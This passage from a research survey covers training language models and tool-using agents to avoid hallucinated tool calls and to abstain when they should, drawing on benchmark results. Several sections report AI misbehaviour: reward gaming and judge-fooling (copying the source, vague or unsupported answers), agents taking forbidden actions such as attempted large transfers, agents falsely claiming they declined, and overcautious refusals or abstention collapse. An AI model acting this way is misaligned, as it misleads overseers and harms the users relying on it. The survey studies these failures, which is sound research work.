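| Ordinary examples only | 50.8% | 65.3% | 49.2% | 65.1% |
| StepTool | 52.9% | 65.7% | 46.5% | 67.3% |
| Fine-tuning stage only | 23.4% | 69.6% | 25.7% | 67.5% |
| DPO only | 46.1% | 66.3% | 45.4% | 67.9% |
| Both losses at once | 17.7% | 73.7% | 24.7% | 66.1% |
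| Relign (fine-tuning, then DPO) | 14.6% | 77.2% | 17.6% | 73.0% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the fall in hallucination, while DPO alone has little effect. This is probably because a model that has never learned to ask for another tool rarely does so in its samples, leaving few such responses for DPO to reinforce. GRPO has the same limitation when a model never abstains.

The reliable pass rate covers both solvable and unsolvable tasks, so it could rise even if capability fell. However, Xu and colleagues report that Relign also improved results on the solvable tasks. They then tested Llama on APIBench, a separate benchmark, and supplied the correct tool each time. Accuracy rose by 1.7 to 2.8 points on the benchmark's three parts, and hallucination fell on all of them.

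These results are evidence against an unavoidable trade-off, but the test favours Relign in some ways. GPT-4o judged both the training pairs and the test responses, and Xu and colleagues created the unsolvable test tasks in much the same way as the training tasks. Relign may also depend on familiar tool definitions. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that Relign increased hallucination under most changes to those definitions.

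### Preference training that preserved accuracy

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that honesty needn't reduce tool-call accuracy. Its benchmark gives a model four possible responses to a request: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and an admission that it can't help. Every request needs a tool, so a direct answer is always a hallucination. The benchmark records which response has the highest probability under the model, and counts a tool hallucination when that response is a tool call but no tools are available.

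They trained two Mistral-NeMo-Minitron models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, using two methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses. The second was reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a target margin between two responses rather than always widening it. Half of the preference data paired a correct response with another type of response. The other half paired a correct tool call with a flawed version, such as one with a wrong argument, to protect the model's skill at making them.

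The last two columns come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. One measures the accuracy of calls when a suitable tool is available, and the other how often the model makes no call when the tools are irrelevant.

| Model | Training | Tool hallucination | Call accuracy | Irrelevant tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary tool-use data | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B | Fine-tuning with When2Call data | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
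| 4B | RPO | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B | Ordinary tool-use data | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B | Fine-tuning with When2Call data | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B | RPO | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Fine-tuning lowered both models' call accuracy by about 5 or 6 points. RPO reduced hallucination further, and it lowered call accuracy by 3.9 points in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. The trade-off therefore depended on the training method and the model, even though the two methods used similar data. A model that favours a correct response in a multiple-choice test won't necessarily write one, but the results on irrelevant tools are consistent with the multiple-choice results.

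A test on a reasoning model found gains in both accuracy and reliability. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA describes applying DPO to its open 30-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 2,000 maths and science problems, and NVIDIA paired them under three conditions:

- With no tools listed, correct solutions beat incorrect ones.
- With tools listed, correct solutions again beat incorrect ones.
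- With no tools listed, any solution containing a tool call counted as the rejected response.

After only 50 training steps, the share of responses that called a missing tool fell from 1.25% to 0% on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, and from 8.33% to 0.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.6% on AIME and from 65.2% to 69.2% on GPQA.

The two goals were easy to combine here because the model could solve these problems without tools. Calling a missing tool wasted effort that the model could have spent working out the answer. In Yin and colleagues' test, by contrast, the model has to give up on the task when the tool is missing. NVIDIA also didn't report accuracy with tools available, so it is unclear whether the model became reluctant to use them.

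### Possible causes of the loss

One possible cause is that the preferred responses were not generated by the model being trained. *P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, argues on theoretical grounds that DPO learns almost nothing from a preferred response whose probability under the reference model is close to zero. The argument doesn't hold at the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical. The margin is then zero however unlikely the response is, so the pair gets its normal weight.

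The problem can appear later. Suppose the preferred response starts with a probability of $10^{-30}$ and training raises it to $10^{-10}$, while the rejected response's probability stays the same. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin rises to 4.6 and the pair's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.01, so DPO almost stops reinforcing the preferred response even though the model still practically never gives it.

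Xu and colleagues and NVIDIA avoided this by sampling responses from their own models. But outside responses don't always reduce capability. Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on calls from an existing dataset and alternatives written by another model, Mixtral 8x22B, and it kept its accuracy. Outside responses may explain the loss in ReCall-7B, but this is conjecture, because none of these groups compared outside responses with a model's own on the same model, and it is unclear whether Yin and colleagues used outside responses.

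DPO can also make the correct call less likely, because its loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. Suppose a model makes the correct call 60% of the time, evasively refuses 20% of the time and does something else, such as writing a faulty call, 20% of the time. If training changes these figures to 50%, 5% and 45%, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$, even though the model makes the correct call less often.

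Researchers have measured this effect, known as likelihood displacement, in ordinary preference training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected responses both became much less likely after DPO, on both training and test data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that describe the effect. A common remedy is to add a supervised loss that keeps the preferred response likely. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) does this when training models to abstain if neither their own knowledge nor the retrieved documents contain the answer. NVIDIA also used a small supervised loss.

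It's unclear whether displacement explains the drop in ReCall-7B's reward. *DPO-Shift* links displacement to similarity between the two responses, and a correct call has little in common with an evasive refusal. Ross and colleagues' pairs of nearly identical calls should have been more vulnerable, yet call accuracy held up in the larger model, perhaps because RPO doesn't keep widening the margin. Yin and colleagues could test for displacement by measuring the probability of correct calls before and after DPO.

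The ratio of the two kinds of pair could have a large effect. Suppose the model can't tell whether a tool fits a request, and a share $s$ of the pairs for such requests prefer admitting that no tool fits. If we treat every admission or refusal as the same response, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{call})}{\pi_\theta(\text{admit})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{call})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{admit})}\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

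At the minimum of the loss, the odds of making a call are unchanged if equal numbers of pairs favour the call and the admission. If 60% of the pairs favour the admission and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds fall by a factor of 58. Training usually stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, but even a modest imbalance pushes the model towards refusing whenever it is unsure.

In supervised fine-tuning, Ross and colleagues got the best overall results with two tool-call examples for every admission or follow-up question. They also raised the share of tool calls in their preference data to keep the model from becoming too cautious. This supports the idea that the ratio matters, but only a series of DPO runs with different ratios could show how much of ReCall-7B's loss it explains.

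Yin and colleagues applied DPO after capability training. Standard DPO would then keep the model close to ReCall-7B, which has a strong tendency to invent tools. The preference pairs also don't directly reward success on long tasks, so DPO wouldn't necessarily restore skills that the model loses during this stage.

*ToolRLA* (2026) describes a system that deals with invented tools before and during reinforcement learning. About 5% of its fine-tuning examples show a model calling a tool that doesn't exist, receiving an error message and choosing a valid tool. The program that runs the tools sends the same kind of message during use. Calls to invented tools fell from about 8% after fine-tuning to less than 1% after GRPO, whereas GRPO made them far more common in ReCall. The two systems differ in many other ways, so it remains conjecture that Yin and colleagues' order of training caused the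 loss.

### From preference pairs to direct rewards

Researchers used preferences to balance helpfulness against hallucination before applying them to tool use. In 2024, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF) trained a reward model on comparisons that depended on what the language model knew, ranking correct answers above refusals and refusals above wrong answers. Factuality-aware alignment, from the same year, added pairs that favoured the more factual of two responses. Later preference methods focused more closely on over-abstention. For example, *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses preference pairs to correct the excessive refusals that remain after supervised fine-tuning.

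Much of the newer work rewards the model's own attempts directly, as TruthRL does for factual questions. NVIDIA left DPO out of its released model because reinforcement learning had reduced invented tool calls by a similar amount. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines separate rewards for the final answer, the format and the decision whether to call a tool. On When2Call, this raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy from 69.4% to 80.8%. Without the decision reward, accuracy reached only 72.5%.

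Direct rewards also let a developer set the balance with a weight instead of a ratio of pairs. *Act Wisely* (2026) varied the weight on avoiding unnecessary tool calls in a model that works with images. Task performance improved as the weight rose from 0 to 0.10 and then to 0.15, but a higher weight made the model use tools too little on difficult tasks. Avoiding an unnecessary call is easier than reporting that a necessary tool is missing, but a similar series of runs would show how much reward ReCall-7B has to give up.

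## Putting several rewards into one objective

The simplest way to balance capability against reliability is to weight each reward and add them up, but the model may not end up with the balance the developer intended. GRPO's normalisation can erase differences between rewards, and a model may learn an easy reward at the expense of a hard one. Researchers have tried several remedies, but most of their experiments don't reward abstention, so the results are better evidence about how to combine rewards than about whether a model can learn both to solve problems and to abstain when it should.

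Let $C$ be a capability reward and $H$ a reliability reward, each between 0 and 1.

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise $\mathbb{E}[w_C C + w_H H]$ |
| Product | Maximise $\mathbb{E}[C \times H]$ |
| Constraint | Maximise $\mathbb{E}[C]$ while keeping $\mathbb{E}[1-H] \le \delta$ |
| Stages | Maximise $\mathbb{E}[C]$, then start from that model and maximise $\mathbb{E}[H] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ |

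### Weighted sums and the Pareto frontier

TruthRL's three-valued reward is already a weighted sum. Wei and colleagues define its objective as $w_1$ times accuracy, plus $w_2$ times the abstention rate, minus $w_3$ times the hallucination rate. Each choice of weights should give a different trade-off among the three.

The best available compromises form the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other available model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For example, four of Yin and colleagues' models are, from highest to lowest SynTool reward, ReCall-7B, its DPO version, the model trained without reasoning and the original model. Each has a lower no-tool hallucination rate than the one before it, so none of the four beats another on both measures.

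A weighted sum can miss points on the frontier. Suppose model A scores 80 on capability and 20 on reliability, model B scores 45 on both, and model C scores 20 and 80. All three are on the frontier. With equal weights, A and C score 50 and B scores 45. Any other weights raise either A or C above 50 and leave B at 45, so no weights ever select B. A developer could do better than B by sending each request to A or C at random, which averages 50 on both measures. But a developer who can deploy only one model, and needs at least 40 on each measure, needs a method other than a weighted sum to find B.

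Changing the reward weights may barely affect the model's behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, retrained TruthRL with different abstention rewards and found that its coverage barely changed. Jha and colleagues, by contrast, call the abstention reward a "direct and effective control" over the trade-off, although one of their models went from almost never abstaining to abstaining on every question. Part of the problem may be that GRPO's normalisation can cancel out the effect of the abstention reward's size.

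Even when the weights work, each setting produces one model with one balance between the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a developer generally has to retrain when the harm from errors changes. A developer can train one model to handle many penalties, but in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) such a model did worse than separate models each specialized for one penalty.

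### Information lost in a normalised sum

GRPO was designed for a single reward, and developers usually extend it by adding the rewards before normalising. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, show that this discards information. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a task and two checks each award 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are exactly the same, even though the better attempt now passes both checks. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. The formula used earlier in this report would give −1 and +1 in both cases.)

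GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

It then normalises the totals across the whole batch, so adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The table leaves out this step and gives both rewards a weight of 1.

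| Totals for the two attempts | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 1, each passing a different check | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The last row matters most for a trade-off between capability and reliability, and GDPO doesn't change it. Liu and colleagues give a similar example with three attempts, in which one reward is 1, 1, 0 and the other is 0, 0, 1, and state that GDPO produces non-zero advantages. Each reward's advantages are non-zero, but the two sets are exact opposites, so they cancel when the weights are equal. Unequal weights give non-zero advantages under both methods. In a group of two, GRPO's advantages are ±0.71 however small the difference in weights, while GDPO's grow with the difference.

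### GDPO's tool-calling experiments

To test GDPO on tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples. The format reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, argument names and argument values matched those in a reference answer. The table gives the models' results on the third version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, averaged over five runs.

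| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO improved accuracy over GRPO by 2.6 points in the smaller model and 1.7 in the larger one. With the division removed altogether, the model never learned the format. One likely reason is that the correctness reward has a range six times as wide as the format reward, so without the division, groups of attempts that differ only in format produce much smaller updates.

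Neither reward encourages the model to abstain when no tool fits. A call to an invented tool can be perfectly formatted, and the training examples come with correct calls to make. The leaderboard includes some tests with irrelevant tools, but the paper reports only broader averages, so GDPO's effect on invented calls is unknown.

### Weights that change during training

Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, can amplify noise in a reward that the model has nearly mastered. *SAW* (He, Bi et al., 2026) describes a case in which the remaining differences in such a reward are only ±0.05 and are just noise. GDPO magnifies them to ±1.41, almost as large as the ±1.73 from a reward that the model is still learning, and the noise changes which attempt ranks higher. In the paper's GRPO run on tool calling, correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, before the model had made much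 progress on format.

SAW, or stage-aware dynamic weighting, shifts weight towards rewards that still vary. It computes each reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean, and sets

$$w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

With GDPO, it multiplies these weights by the number of rewards to keep the updates the same size. The table shows accuracy on the fourth version of the Berkeley leaderboard.

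| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 32.6% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| 3B | 36.3% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 36.6% |

The gains range from 0.1 to 1.0 points, and each average is over four evaluation runs of the same trained model. SAW adds less than 3% to training time. The results are also a partial check on GDPO by a group that didn't develop it, and GDPO did slightly worse than GRPO on the 3-billion-parameter model.

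SAW weights rewards by how much they vary, regardless of how much they matter, which could be a drawback for reliability. For a reward of 0 or 1 that the model earns a fraction $\mu$ of the time, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-\mu)/\mu}$. If the model solves half its tasks and avoids inventing tools 99% of the time, the reliability reward gets only 9% of the weight. The developer of a banking agent might care most about the remaining 1% of cases. He and colleagues allow fixed priority weights on top of SAW's, but the developer would again have to choose them.

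### Products and conditional rewards

Reducing the weight on an easy reward doesn't always stop it from dominating training. When Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with rewards for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens, the models learned to stay under the limit within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Saying "I don't know" may be a similarly easy way to earn a reliability reward, which would be consistent with the cases of abstention collapse.

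Their remedy was to give the length reward only to correct answers. Under GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The conditional reward is the product of two binary rewards, one for correctness and one for length, so a response earns it only if it is both correct and within the length limit.

*ToolRLA*, which trains an assistant for financial advisers, uses a product to score tool calls:

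$$R_{\text{correct}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{arguments}}$$

The first factor is 0 if the model invents a tool name and 1 otherwise. The other two measure the share of required tools that the model called and the accuracy of its arguments. Because the three factors are multiplied, a call to an invented tool gets 0 even if the other two scores are perfect, whereas an average would give it 0.67. The full reward then adds scores for format and efficiency, and subtracts 10 for breaking financial rules. The other scores total at most 3, so a response that breaks the rules always ranks below one that obeys them.

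On 500 internal queries, multiplying the three reward factors gave a tool-call error rate of 15% and a task completion rate of 88%. Adding them gave 22% and 80%, slightly worse than a plain binary reward (21% and 82%). These results favor multiplying, but they come from a single author's private benchmark. Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. The final system completes 91% of the 500 queries, leaving about 45 failures, yet the error analysis covers 200.

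The fall in invented tool calls from about 8% to under 1% can't be credited to the product alone. The paper attributes it to three defences working together: the error messages and recovery examples described earlier, and a prompt that lists every valid tool at each step. The fine-tuned model had already seen the recovery examples, so the later fall must come mainly from reinforcement learning, the error messages or both. No run removes one of them to separate their effects.

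A product also has the same flaw as the binary reward, because a model that honestly abstains gets no reward if $C$ depends on completing the task. To reward abstention, the developer has to know in advance which tasks the model can't do, mark them as impossible, and count admitting that it can't do them as success.

### Limits on hallucination

Instead of guessing the right weight, a developer can set a limit on errors and let training find the weight. With $h = 1 - H$ as the cost of hallucination and $\delta$ as the permitted average, the constrained problem becomes

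$$\max_\theta \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[C] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[h] - \delta\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\bar h - \delta)\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the current penalty for hallucination, $\bar h$ is the hallucination rate measured in the latest batch, and $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty changes. If the limit is 5%, the measured rate is 12% and $\eta$ is 1, the penalty rises by 0.07. Once the rate drops below 5%, the penalty starts to fall.

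At any moment the model is still maximising a weighted sum, so the method can have trouble reaching the same points. If the developer of models A, B and C requires a reliability of 45, B is the best single choice, but either A or C scores highest at each value of $\lambda$, and training may swing between them as the penalty changes. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) proves that the gap between the two versions of the problem depends on how well the model's parameters can represent all possible policies. A sufficiently flexible model could act as a random mixture of A and C, and the gap would disappear.

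The limit can also apply to capability. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shortens a model's reasoning while requiring its accuracy to stay within a set tolerance of a reference model's. The same method could minimise ReCall-7B's hallucination rate while holding its task reward near 0.45. This would test Yin and colleagues' trade-off more directly than a single DPO run.

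GRPO's normalisation causes a problem here too. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that if a developer combines the reward and the costs before normalising, raising one multiplier also changes the relative weight of every other term. They instead normalise the reward and each cost separately before combining them, as GDPO does. They report that their method kept closer to the limits in a grid game, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, and that task performance was the same or better. None of these limits concerned hallucination.

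Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, did apply a constraint to hallucination, in models that answer questions about images. They first had volunteers judge whether statements matched pictures, and called hallucinations "elusive" if people often missed them or took a long time to judge them. If a share $a$ of people judged an item correctly, a wrong answer from the model on that item counts as $1-a$ toward the limit, so the limit applies mostly to errors that users would miss. Their method, DAPO-V, adds this constraint to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The fixed penalty in the table uses the same $1-a$ values with $\lambda = 1$ throughout.

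| Model | Training | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on elusive items | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Accuracy only | 70.0% | 44.5% | 0.169 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Fixed penalty | 73.6% | 50.7% | 0.153 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO-V | 72.8% | 54.2% | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy only | 77.8% | 58.9% | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Fixed penalty | 77.5% | 59.6% | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO-V | 78.3% | 64.7% | 0.112 |
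| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Accuracy only | 77.3% | 56.8% | 0.146 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Fixed penalty | 78.5% | 63.8% | 0.123 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | DAPO-V | 79.0% | 65.1% | 0.118 |

DAPO-V improved accuracy on elusive items by 6 to 10 points over accuracy-only training and also raised overall accuracy. But the models got no credit for abstaining, so they could reduce the penalty only by getting more answers right. Both goals therefore required more correct answers, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when the goals conflict.

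The models may not have met the limit either. A limit of 0.1 worked best on the validation data, and if the main runs used it, all three models exceeded it on the test set. The penalty would then have kept rising for much of training, and the method would have acted more like a gradually increasing weight than a limit.

A limit on an average can hide a serious error. *LACONIC* (2026) sensibly limits the average length of responses, so that hard problems can use more tokens. For hallucination, *The Weakest Link* (2026) notes that if the average penalty over $T$ steps must stay below $d$, the penalty for a single step can be as high as $T \times d$. An agent that takes 50 steps under a limit of 0.02 could invent one bank transfer and still comply. The paper instead applies the limit to every opening portion of the response, which catches early errors but becomes looser as the response gets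 longer.

### Training in stages

A developer can also avoid adding the rewards together. DCPO applies each reward to different tokens in the same response, and KARL, from Gao and colleagues, introduces its full abstention reward only halfway through training.

A later training stage can create new problems. When *ToolRLA* added a DPO stage to stop subtle breaches of financial rules, the model at first refused 8% of requests that it should have answered. Adding about 300 preference pairs in which a helpful response ranked above an overcautious one, and doubling $\beta$ to 0.2, reduced this to 1.5%.

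Zhang and colleagues separate the goals completely. Their method, TAPS, trains a model with GRPO and a binary reward, then uses a separate confidence score to decide which answers to withhold. This provides the equal-coverage comparison missing from the original work on TruthRL. They write the error rate among answered questions, at coverage $c$, as

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

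Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions that replaced wrong answers. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the original model gets 38 wrong, and a threshold withholds 40 answers, of which 32 are wrong. The threshold doesn't correct any answers, so $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 0. The error rate on the 60 remaining answers is $0.38/0.6 - 0 - (0.4/0.6)\times 0.8$, or 10%.

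Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions replaced answers that the original model would have got wrong. The original model did just as well (84.6%) when it abstained below a confidence threshold, with confidence measured by how closely several sampled answers agreed in meaning. With a simpler confidence score based on token probabilities, the figure was only 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly, which ordinary accuracy training can also achieve.

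TAPS, which uses a small classifier trained on the model's activations, had an error rate averaging 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at equal coverage. It won 17 of 27 comparisons, but chance alone would produce at least 17 wins about 12% of the time, so the two methods may be equally good. Even if they are, TAPS has the advantage that its developer can change the coverage by moving a threshold. These comparisons covered factual questions and did not test tasks with missing tools.

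### Gaming a reliability reward

All these methods assume that the reliability reward measures reliability. If it comes from an imperfect judge, training will favour errors that the judge misses. Suppose right answers score 1, wrong ones −1 and abstentions 0, and the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers as right. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above 37.5%, rather than the 50% needed with a perfect judge. The effect can grow during training, as the model learns which kinds of wrong answer the judge accepts.

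A model can earn a high reward from a judge by copying its source. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) describes a reward based on HHEM, a model that checks whether a source document supports a summary. The insurance model started copying its prompt word for word, since a source always supports its own text. Its developers added a penalty for copying and a requirement to keep to one language. The final 32-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-32B, with almost no loss on general benchmarks. But HHEM was used for both the reward and the test, so part of the improvement may come from learning to score well on HHEM.

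Vague answers can pass the same kind of check. The summary "The policy covers some losses and excludes others" is supported by almost any insurance document but is useless to a customer. Rules based on forbidden phrases can also miss unsupported guesses. In *ToolRLA*, an adviser asked whether a client had made any large withdrawals, and the model added that the client "may be losing confidence in the market". The rule checker passed this guess because it checked for things like promised returns.

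A model can also raise its reward by stopping early. *ToolRLA*'s efficiency score is $1 - (n - n^*)/n^*$, where $n$ is the number of steps the model took and $n^*$ is the number it needed. On a task that needs four tools, one per step, a model that stops after the first correct call would score 1.75 for efficiency, 0.25 for correctness and 1 for format. The total is 3, the same as for finishing the task. The paper gives the efficiency score a maximum of 1, so the system presumably caps it, but a model that quits immediately would still get the maximum efficiency score.

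Adding a second reward helps against this kind of gaming, but the benefit doesn't always last. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) trained models without answer keys. When the only reward was for the model's confidence in its own tokens, its responses shrank to templates of about 100 tokens. Adding a reward for agreement between sampled answers, and normalising the two rewards separately as in GDPO, made training more stable. The model still broke down at around step 240 unless training also penalised the small share of tokens driving the collapse.

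Training can make a model's errors harder to catch even when the reward is accurate. Pang and colleagues asked ten people to check 100 false image descriptions from each version of LLaVA-OneVision. The checkers spotted 70% of the original model's errors but 60% after training that rewarded only accuracy, possibly because that training had removed the more obvious mistakes. After training with DAPO-V, they spotted 77%. A lower hallucination rate could therefore leave users with fewer errors that are more likely to fool them, so developers need to measure how easily people notice those errors.

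## Training agents to know when not to use a tool

An agent that searches the web or edits files often can't tell whether it can finish a task until it has started, so it has to decide after every tool result whether to continue, answer or abstain. Current agents often make this decision badly, even after seeing evidence that they should stop. One training method made a small search agent much more selective but lowered its accuracy by about two points. An ordinary program can catch some errors, such as calls to tools that don't exist, without a new training objective.

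### Abstaining partway through a task

Suppose a search agent earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining. It has a 40% chance of finding the document it needs. With the document, its answer has a 90% chance of being right, and without it, a guess has a 5% chance.

| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Searches, then always answers | 0.39 |
| Declines at once | 0.50 |
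| Searches, then answers only if it finds the document | 0.66 |

The agent does best by searching first, but it has to learn how. Early in training, it might find the document only 10% of the time, and answer correctly in half of those cases. If it searches, answers only when it finds the document, and declines otherwise, it earns 0.50 on average, no more than if it declines at once. Declining takes one short reply, while a successful search takes several good decisions in a row, so the agent can settle on declining before it learns to search.

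An agent that declines at once also earns the same final reward, 0.5, as one that searches carefully and finds nothing, although only the second gives the user evidence that the answer is hard to find.

Agents that act on the world can also abstain too late. A chatbot can correct a wrong answer, but an agent that cancels a flight before checking for a replacement may leave the user without a flight. In *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use "compliance bias" to mean an agent's tendency to proceed without the information, evidence or permission it needs. They attribute it to rewards and benchmarks that favour proceeding.

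### How well current agents abstain

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task, and should either decline the other or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ in one detail of the request, the environment or the tools. For example, two records of a document's date might agree in one task and conflict in the other.

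The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always declines scores 0%, and one that chooses at random can't average more than 25%. A program checks whether the agent took any forbidden action, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's final message declined the task.

The best agents scored just under 60%, and the average was 45.7%. The table gives paired accuracy for six models, overall and in the easiest and hardest of the eight scenarios.

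| Model | Overall | Necessary tool missing | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 96.7% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 86.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 75.4% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 55.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 38.0% | 16.9% |

A missing tool was the easiest scenario for these models, although it caused a small model to invent calls on 90% of requests in Yin and colleagues' tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro and both Claude models in the table abstained every time the tool was missing on pairs where they had completed the solvable task. Conflicting evidence was much harder, probably because the agent has to compare several results and notice that they disagree.

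Agents completed 80.6% of the solvable tasks but correctly abstained on only 59.1% of the others. Agents with similar overall scores can balance the two differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored nearly the same overall, but Gemini completed more of the solvable tasks (90.5% vs. 76.5%), while Opus correctly abstained on more of the others (79.0% vs. 65.4%).

Liu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's success on the half of each pair it should complete and its success on the half it should decline, with an average correlation of −0.10. They conclude that better task-solving won't by itself produce better abstention. Newer Claude and Gemini models were 13 and 22 points more accurate than their predecessors on tasks they should decline, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. Developers change many things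 between versions, so we can't tell from these trends which kind of training was responsible.

Not every failed abstention was equally serious. When they should have abstained, agents behaved in four ways:

- In 59.9% of runs, they abstained and said so.
- In 17.8%, they took no forbidden action but didn't say they were declining.
- In 19.7%, they went ahead.
- In 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have declined.

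False claims of restraint were most common in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at about 10% and 9% of runs on tasks that involved changing something. In another case, three models tried to transfer \$5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

On some tasks, the problem became apparent only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent continued even though a tool result had already shown why it should stop, so better information wouldn't have prevented most of them. Many reasoning models similarly write about their uncertainty and then answer anyway.

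*Agentic Abstention*, by Luo, Wen and Wang (2026), measures whether agents stop and how quickly. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the benchmark adapts online shopping, command-line and question-answering tests so that some tasks are impossible, for instance because the request rests on a false premise or the shop does not stock the item. The researchers found that agents often fail to recognize when they should stop.

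*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a later, harder test by several of the same researchers, with results for newer models. It contains 60 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request, and only the environment determines whether the agent can fulfil it, so the agent has to investigate to find out.

| Model | Abstained correctly | Both tasks in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 70.0% |
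| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.3% | 66.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0% | 38.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.3% | 48.3% |
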